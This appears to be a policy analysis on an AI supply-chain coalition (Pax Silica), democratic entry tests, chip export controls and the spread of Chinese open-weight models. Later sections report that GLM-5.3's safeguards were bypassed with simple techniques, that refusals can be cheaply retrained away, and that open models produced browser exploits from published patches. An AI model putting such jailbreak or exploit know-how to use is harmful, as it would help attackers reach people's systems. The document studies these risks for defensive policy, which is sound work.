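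The funding is uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be less than 0.05% of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters this year, which helps explain why Washington values members with capital.

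The most concrete project is a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama. It would combine customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to pick out suspicious shipments and speed trusted ones through. The State Department offered up to $50 million for each award, although its public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winner by 17 November. According to Tanner and colleagues, the money comes from a repurposed fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and a successful pilot would expand to other members.

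### The San Francisco declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments met in San Francisco and signed a second declaration, on protecting technology. The signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times lists all ten and links to the State Department's text, and Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names the same ten beneath a State Department photograph. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from that day, incorrectly gives the number as nine.

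The signatories planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They also agreed on a definition of "sensitive" technology, which, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), includes software, materials, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create an economic, military or intelligence risk. Without a shared definition, Japanese and Emirati officials could both promise to guard sensitive technology and mean different things by it. But the declaration creates no treaty obligations, and each government will decide later how to act on it.

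China is the obvious target, though the signatories do not name it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused them of building an "exclusive small circle". The group is small, but ideology does not explain its membership, since it excludes most European democracies and includes two Gulf monarchies.

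Pax Silica also faces opposition inside its member states. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. An absolute monarchy can approve a site like this with much less public argument, which makes it an attractive partner for companies that want to build quickly but also makes it harder to find out what local residents think.

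### How democratic the existing groups are

Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates political rights and civil liberties in each country every year and classifies the country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The ratings below come from its 2025 edition, which covers 2024. The first row shows the Pax Silica members as of June 2026. The percentages exclude the EU and the European Commission because they have no rating.

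| Group | Free | Partly Free | Not Free | Share rated Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | El Salvador, India, Philippines, Singapore | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| San Francisco declaration | Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | India, Singapore | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 6 of 10 (60%) |
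| Call for Control | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Spain | Kenya, Moldova, Singapore | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Paris Declaration | Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | Sierra Leone | Bahrain | 7 of 9 (78%) |

Each group has a democratic majority and at least one member rated Not Free. The groups that want more testing of frontier models are not consistently more democratic than the one concerned with supply chains. The San Francisco group has the lowest share of democracies, although it focuses on protecting sensitive technology, where one might expect governments to choose their partners most carefully.

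"Free" is a stricter standard than holding competitive elections. If India and the Philippines count as democracies, Pax Silica's share rises to 18 of 23, or 78 percent. But V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, has classed India as an "electoral autocracy" for years. It has also moved Israel from its top category, liberal democracy, to the one below. A coalition that relied on ratings would have to choose whose ratings to use and where to draw the line, and everyone would know in advance which countries each choice would admit.

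Freedom House rated the United States Free, with 84 points out of 100, but that rating covers the year before Trump returned to office. V-Dem's 2025 report, based on the same year's evidence, classed the country as a liberal democracy but warned that its democracy was deteriorating unusually fast. If a coalition led by the United States reviewed its members every year, it might one day have to put the United States on probation. If it exempted the United States, the other members could fairly ask why the test applied to them.

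### What the test would cost

A rule that admitted only countries rated Free would remove seven of the 23 states from Pax Silica. Among those seven, Kazakhstan mines around two-fifths of the world's uranium, the Philippines is the second-largest producer of nickel, and Qatar is one of the largest producers of helium, which chipmakers need. Singapore makes roughly a tenth of the world's chips, according to its government, and India trains a large share of the engineers who design them. The United Arab Emirates has money, cheap energy and a site for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, about as much power as Leicht thinks a frontier project for middle powers would need.

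The most important chokepoints in chipmaking are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which Freedom House rates Free. None of the seven controls them. Democracies could therefore deny advanced chips to China without help from the Gulf. The test would mainly be a problem for a coalition that also wants to build data centres quickly and buy its minerals from friendly countries.

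Democracies could replace some of what they lost. Norway's wealth fund is larger than any in the Gulf, but its rules keep it mostly in listed shares and bonds. Changing those rules would take a debate in parliament, whereas an Emirati fund can commit billions to a single data centre. Uranium from Canada or Australia could replace some of Kazakhstan's, but it would cost more and take several years to mine.

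An excluded state can also take its assets elsewhere. China would welcome Gulf investment and Kazakh minerals, and a government that democracies had publicly labelled unfit might be less careful about passing on technology it already had. India, with a fifth of the world's people, would be the greatest loss. It has good reasons to stay out of both camps and would be unlikely to forgive being excluded while smaller countries were admitted.

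### Three groups founded on democratic values

Governments have tried to build technology groups around democratic values before. Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 with thirteen other founding members, who committed to human rights and democratic values. The first Trump administration had held back, fearing that the group would lead to heavy regulation. Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, eventually presented membership as a way to counter China's use of AI against civil liberties.

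The partnership's expert groups, on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, produced reports and small pilot projects but had no power to make rules. Despite its values, its membership did not stay democratic for long. Singapore was a founder, and Türkiye, which Freedom House already rated Not Free, joined in 2022. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. It kept its name but no longer has a separate programme.

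President Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy was much larger, with about 110 governments invited to the first meeting, held online in December 2021. The guest list was immediately controversial because it included Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all rated Not Free, but left out Hungary and Singapore, which had better ratings. American officials had evidently weighed regional balance and strategic interests along with democracy, but they never published a rule explaining the list.

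Governments made hundreds of promises at the first summit, many of them vague or already under way. The most useful results were narrower. The United States and several partners wrote a voluntary code on using export controls to keep surveillance technology away from governments that abuse human rights, and in 2023 eleven governments agreed to work together against the misuse of commercial spyware. Both dealt with what governments do, so a state could support them without settling whether it was a democracy.

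South Korea hosted the third democracy summit in March 2024. That December its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Members of parliament climbed fences to get into the building and voted the decree down within hours, and the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office. The episode supports both sides of the argument about a democratic test, because the leader of a host country tried to suspend democratic politics and its institutions stopped him. There has been no fourth summit on the same scale, since the project depended on Biden's administration and Trump had no interest in continuing it.

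The Declaration for the Future of the Internet grew out of the same effort. The Biden administration first planned an "alliance" with commitments on trusted technology, then settled for a non-binding text, which about sixty partners, including the EU, endorsed in April 2022. They promised, among other things, not to shut down the internet. India, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse it. Senegal signed, then cut off mobile internet during protests in June 2023, and Niger's army overthrew its elected government a month later. The signatories had no procedure for responding to either event. After a few follow-up meetings, the declaration received little attention.

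All three groups let in states that did not fit their stated values, and none gave members a benefit valuable enough to make them change their behaviour. Pax Silica offers potentially valuable benefits but has no stated values beyond commerce and security. A coalition that combined such benefits with political values would be new. It would also face more pressure over its entry rules than these groups did, because a state left out would face the expense of being cut off from the chip supply rather than the embarrassment of missing a summit.

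### Judging states by what they do

A coalition could admit any state, democratic or not, that required tests of frontier models, reported serious incidents and limited the use of AI for surveillance. This is close to Amodei's terms for countries that join after the founders. These conditions suit the safety problem better than a democratic test, since a badly tested model is dangerous whoever governs the country it comes from. G42, one of the first two developers to promise outside compliance reviews, is from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

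The United States already makes bargains of this kind. BowerGroupAsia notes that the United Arab Emirates pledged to align its national security regulations with American standards as part of cooperation on data centres. The pledge is meant to protect technology and does not help Emirati dissidents, but it shows that an autocracy will accept conditions in return for chips.

Money-laundering rules have a longer record. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, includes China and Saudi Arabia among its members. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well officials enforce them, and the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks more wary of doing business there. It put the United Arab Emirates on the list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the authorities had increased investigations and fines. That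 April, the European Parliament refused to remove the country from the EU's own list of high-risk states. Outside pressure changed a non-democracy's conduct in this case, though the task force and the Parliament disagreed about how much.

Checking conduct would be harder for AI, and the three conditions are not equally difficult.

| Condition | What outsiders could check | How a government could cheat |
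|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | Test reports; a repeat of the tests on the released model | Leave out military models, or submit a tamer version |
| Incident reporting | Reports from companies, users and victims abroad | Say nothing about incidents that nobody outside has noticed |
| Limits on AI surveillance | Laws, contracts and court rulings; accounts from journalists and exiles | Pass a good law and exempt the security services |

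Incident reports could mislead a coalition. Suppose two countries each have ten serious incidents, and each government reports only those that journalists or employees would reveal anyway. If that means eight reports from the first country and two from the second, a coalition that counted reports would conclude that the second was four times as safe. To avoid this mistake, the coalition would have to reward disclosure instead of low numbers, and punish an incident much more severely if the government had hidden it.

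Limits on surveillance are the hardest condition to check, because no state will let foreign inspectors search its security service's databases. Outsiders rely on local reporters, lawyers and whistleblowers, who can do this work only if they are fairly free. A strict test of conduct therefore requires some of the same freedoms that a test of democracy would measure.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers oil and mining, requires member governments to publish what they earn from natural resources and to let independent campaigners take part in checking the figures. Its board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 over restrictions on those campaigners, and Azerbaijan left. The board had considered whether people inside the country were free to contradict the government's figures, not whether Azerbaijan held fair elections.

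An AI coalition could similarly require protected channels for whistleblowers, which the Paris signatories have promised, access for foreign evaluators, and courts that can order the release of documents. Singapore might accept most of these requirements for AI companies without changing its political system. Qatar might accept foreign evaluators but would find independent courts much harder to promise.

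Members could also face stricter conditions for more sensitive benefits. Any state could join a system for sharing warnings about AI incidents, because everyone is safer if more governments report. A state that wanted large numbers of advanced chips would have to let inspectors confirm where the chips were and who was using them. The most sensitive intelligence, and models with strong hacking abilities, could be reserved for states whose courts and legislatures supervise their security services. Most states in this last group would be democracies, but any state could see exactly which requirements it had not met, and being a democracy would not be enough without that supervision.

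Enforcement after entry is likely to be the weakest part of either approach. The EU has stricter democratic conditions for new members than any other international body, yet after the European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary in 2018, the other governments went for years without voting to suspend its rights. They had little to gain from fighting a government whose vote they needed on other matters. An AI coalition would similarly hesitate to expel a member that supplied its uranium or hosted its data centres. Smaller, automatic penalties, such as pausing chip deliveries until a member files an overdue incident report, would be easier to impose than expulsion, provided they also applied to the United States.

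## Whether a coalition without China can contain the risks

Even if a coalition of democracies had a fair entry rule, reliable access to American models and a common set of tests, Chinese developers would follow none of its rules. The coalition could protect its members only if it stayed far enough ahead of China to prepare for what Chinese models will be able to do, or if its rules still helped once people could get strong models elsewhere.

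### How far behind Chinese models are

American developers have made every leading model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026.

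Stanford HAI concluded earlier in the year that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a half-year-old model can score only slightly below the newest, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Measuring the lead in months is more useful for a coalition, since its members would use that time to prepare. Neither measure covers models that companies have built but not released.

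The lag of open-weight models matters most for the spread of dangerous abilities, since anyone can download these models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) measure only hacking ability.

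| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China), December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States), December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models on hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, China) on hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

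The British estimate of the gap in hacking was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. On 8 December the institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model finished the hardest one. The US government had barred all foreigners from two models in June, including Mythos 5, but by November anyone could download a Chinese model with similar hacking ability.

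The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States has received about seven times as much as China since 2022. Chips affect both how good a country's best model is and how many copies of it the country can run. If both countries had equally good models of the same size, the United States could put about seven times as many artificial workers on a problem. For a military planner, that might matter more than a lead of a few months.

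### Whether chip controls slow China down

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) agrees with Amodei that export controls have helped American developers stay ahead, but adds that Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. Neither compares China's progress with what it would have been without them.

Some of the best evidence that chip export controls constrain Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. He had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most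 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese production has probably grown since.

Smuggling offsets part of China's chip shortage. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, a range that mainly reflects how little outsiders know. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total. If so, they raise the share of the world's computing power that Chinese companies own from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent. That helps Chinese developers a good deal, but still leaves them with far less computing power than American developers.

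Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model in a data centre there. The Commerce Department's restrictions of November 2026 cover this kind of rental, but officials have to find out who is behind each customer.

Chip controls do even less against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. In a July statement, the committee (2026) relayed a White House suspicion that Moonshot ran a covert platform for this purpose. The accusers are American officials with an interest in the matter. If they are right, distillation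 would help explain how Chinese companies stay so close to American ones with far fewer chips. Part of their progress would also depend on American companies continuing to move ahead.

American export controls have changed too often for a clean test of their effect. AI CERTs' *New U.S. AI Export Controls Reshape China Chip Sales* describes a rule that took effect in January 2026 and replaced a presumption of refusal for some chips with case-by-case review. Ten months later, the Commerce Department tightened access again. The controls have very probably limited how much AI China can train and run. The evidence that they explain the seven-month gap in quality is weaker, because talent, money and copying also affect that gap.

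### What held CoCom together

Western governments ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc for over forty years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members: all the NATO countries of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty governed it. Members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

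They accepted these vetoes because they feared the same enemy and relied on the United States for protection. In the early years they also needed American money, and a 1951 law allowed the United States to cut off aid to a country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But the allies did not accept every American demand. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within months.

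A single breach of export controls could do serious harm. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy. The sale became public only in 1987. The US Congress punished both companies, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter.

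CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each government decides which sales to allow, with no veto by other members, and tells the others about some of its refusals. All members must agree to change the control lists, which has been difficult since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When the United States wanted to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, it negotiated separately with Japan and the Netherlands, and both introduced national controls in 2023.

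An AI coalition would have one advantage over CoCom: far fewer companies make advanced chips and chipmaking machines than made the goods CoCom controlled. But its members would not all see China as CoCom's members saw the Soviet Union, and they trade far more with China than CoCom's members did with the Soviets. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. Washington would have to compensate the Netherlands for losing those sales or threaten it with something worse. Pax Silica currently looks more like the Wassenaar Arrangement than CoCom, because its declaration is non-binding and each member decides for itself.

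CoCom also had to control only physical goods and technical know-how that took time to pass on. A coalition that guarded every chip could still have no way to stop a finished model from spreading, because the model is a file.

### Models that anyone can download

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese open-weight models by the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them,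 which was built into a larger system, would take six months.

Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and without sales to count, the models' spread is hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

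The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's six months suggest a smaller problem, at least for a company with good engineers. But the chairs are right that Beijing wants this dependence, since China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

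Commercial dependence and misuse need different remedies. If Congress banned Chinese models from American businesses, Airbnb would comply and a ransomware gang would not.

A coalition's safety rules work through the developer. A government can fine the company or block its sales, so the company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs filters alongside it, watches for suspicious accounts and withdraws the model if something goes wrong. But someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computers, with no filter or account for the company to monitor. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for GLM-5.3. The developer cannot recall the copies, and the coalition has no authority over a Chinese developer.

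Many attackers would not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) did so with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a test by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading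 models.

South Korea has already seen an attack of this kind. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korea has signed both of the American-led technology declarations and is one of the few countries with a binding law on frontier models. Neither the declarations nor the law gave it any control over a model already on the attacker's computer.

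Coalition members can test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission, as the British and American institutes did jointly in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They can also use these models to find their own weaknesses, and they can require cloud companies to check who is renting large numbers of chips. But they learn from testing what to defend against only after a model is out, when nobody can block its release.

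### China's own export controls

Beijing could reduce this leakage more than any coalition could. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies it wants to control, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The ministry would ban exports of some, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require licences for others, such as AI that helps find software flaws. Public consultation ended on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control.

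For large models, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, any one of these conditions would be enough to require a licence:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.
- The developer trained it on data that China classes as "important".

The first figure is the same as California's threshold, but California wants developers to manage the danger from a model, whereas China's draft mainly controls who outside China can get the technology.

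The draft also leaves out most of the models that worry the coalition, because it exempts technology that a developer has already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the world's top ten, but their published versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, and it is not exempt because it is closed. Foreigners could still use it through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which the draft does not cover.

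Future open releases would get licences almost automatically. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that China wanted to encourage open-source development while keeping AI under human control. The spokesperson also promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which makes China's organisation somewhat like a club.

Beijing could later refuse licences that it now grants automatically. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June on options that range from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Keeping those models in China would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, and a coalition that excludes China would have no part in that decision. Restricting them would also leave Chinese companies and the Chinese army with models that foreigners could no longer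 download and test.

### What free models do to the coalition's offer

Under the earlier condition, a state joins a club if (1 − *p*)*a* + *s* > *c* + *o*, where *o* is the value of staying out. A good free model raises *o*. In the earlier example, a state with a one-in-twenty chance of losing access joined when *o* was 2, because the left side was 6.7 and the right side was 6. If a better free model raises *o* to 3, the right side becomes 7 and the state stays out. The state's decision changes when *o* reaches 2.7, which is 45 percent of the 6 that access to the coalition's chips and models is worth.

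Members could download the free model too, unless the coalition forbade it. But that would not make the coalition's offer more attractive, because a state has no reason to give anything in return for a model it can get free. The coalition can ask for something in return only for what it adds, which is newer models and the chips to run them.

The loss from using an older model depends on the buyer. A company that summarises customer calls may lose almost nothing by using a model that is four months old. A bank searching its own software for flaws wants the best one available, because an attacker might have it.

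Chips are the stronger part of the offer. A model with two trillion parameters takes about a terabyte even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it needs a server with several advanced chips. A health service running it nationwide would need thousands of these chips. As long as Huawei cannot supply enough of them, a government that prefers Chinese models may still want American hardware. This gives the coalition leverage over governments but hardly any over criminals, who can rent a single server by the hour.

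### How long the lead has to last

The best defense of the coalition is that most dangerous abilities appear first in its members' models, which gives members warning and some time to prepare. Anthropic used that time when it restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Without that lead, defenders and attackers would have gained the ability to find such flaws at the same time.

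The interval is long enough only if defenders can recognise the new ability, find the weaknesses it exposes, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines before a similar model is free to download. The times below are rough judgements.

| Danger | Main defence | Time needed | Would 4–7 months be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browsers and phones | Repairs that install themselves | Weeks to a few months | Usually |
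| Attacks on hospital and factory equipment | Repairs by hand, or new equipment | Often more than a year | No |
| An engineered pathogen | Vaccines, protective equipment, screening of DNA orders | A year or more | No |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Reliable methods of control, which do not yet exist | Unknown | Nobody can say |

Installing updates is often the slowest step in fixing software flaws. Microsoft released an update for the flaw that WannaCry exploited almost two months before the attack in May 2017, but many British hospitals had not installed it.

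AI has also made it more dangerous to publish the code of a software repair before users receive it. Firefox's developers do this, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In a study by Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 did so for six releases of the browser and produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Developers can ship repairs sooner after publishing them, and doing so is urgent now that an open-weight model can produce these attacks.

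Defenders may be coping, though with difficulty. So many critical software flaws were found in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that more people and money were going into repairs out of public view, and took reports of overworked responders as a sign that the system was working. He also expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. If it does level off, each new model will find fewer old flaws, and a short lead will be enough to protect more kinds of software.

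Biological defences take longer to prepare. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. That was extraordinarily fast, but billions of people still had to wait for a dose. If a coalition expected an open-weight model to help people make pathogens within seven months, it would have to start preparing its defences before any model had that ability. It could stockpile masks and require companies that sell DNA to screen their orders without knowing which pathogen to expect.

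An ally can have less usable time than the measured lead. If the lead is five months and the ally waits six weeks for access to the American model, it loses more than a quarter of that time. The delay that the White House imposed on British testers in September therefore lost Britain time that a longer American lead would not have made up for.

A lead this short also gives the coalition less time for caution than its supporters suggest. Six months of testing would use up nearly all of the current lead. Giving a model to defenders before the public partly solves this problem, because they can work with it while testing continues. But early access does not help if a model is too dangerous for its developer to run at all. The coalition would then have to choose between stopping and staying ahead, unless China also stopped.

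### Evidence that would decide it

Governments could measure whether the interval is long enough. For each dangerous ability, they would record when a coalition member's model first had it, when defenders in allied countries got access, and when an open-weight model caught up, then count how many important systems had been repaired by that last date. They could start with Project Glasswing. If users had received repairs for nearly all of the serious flaws it found by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the coalition's best reply would hold for cyberattacks. If most of the flaws were still unrepaired, the number discovered would do little to support that reply.

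The chip controls are harder to judge, because a chip bought this year may contribute to a model released next year. If Chinese models' lag grows well beyond seven months by early 2028, after the restrictions of November 2026 have had time to work, the controls will look more effective than they do now. American companies' efforts to stop distillation could also widen the gap. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that did not.

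China's final export list will also matter, as will the next Chinese model to rank among the world's ten best. If its developer publishes the weights as usual, the coalition should plan for intervals of about the present length. If Beijing holds the model back, the interval will grow because of a Chinese decision, and coalition members will have a strong reason to ask what would persuade China to keep withholding such models.
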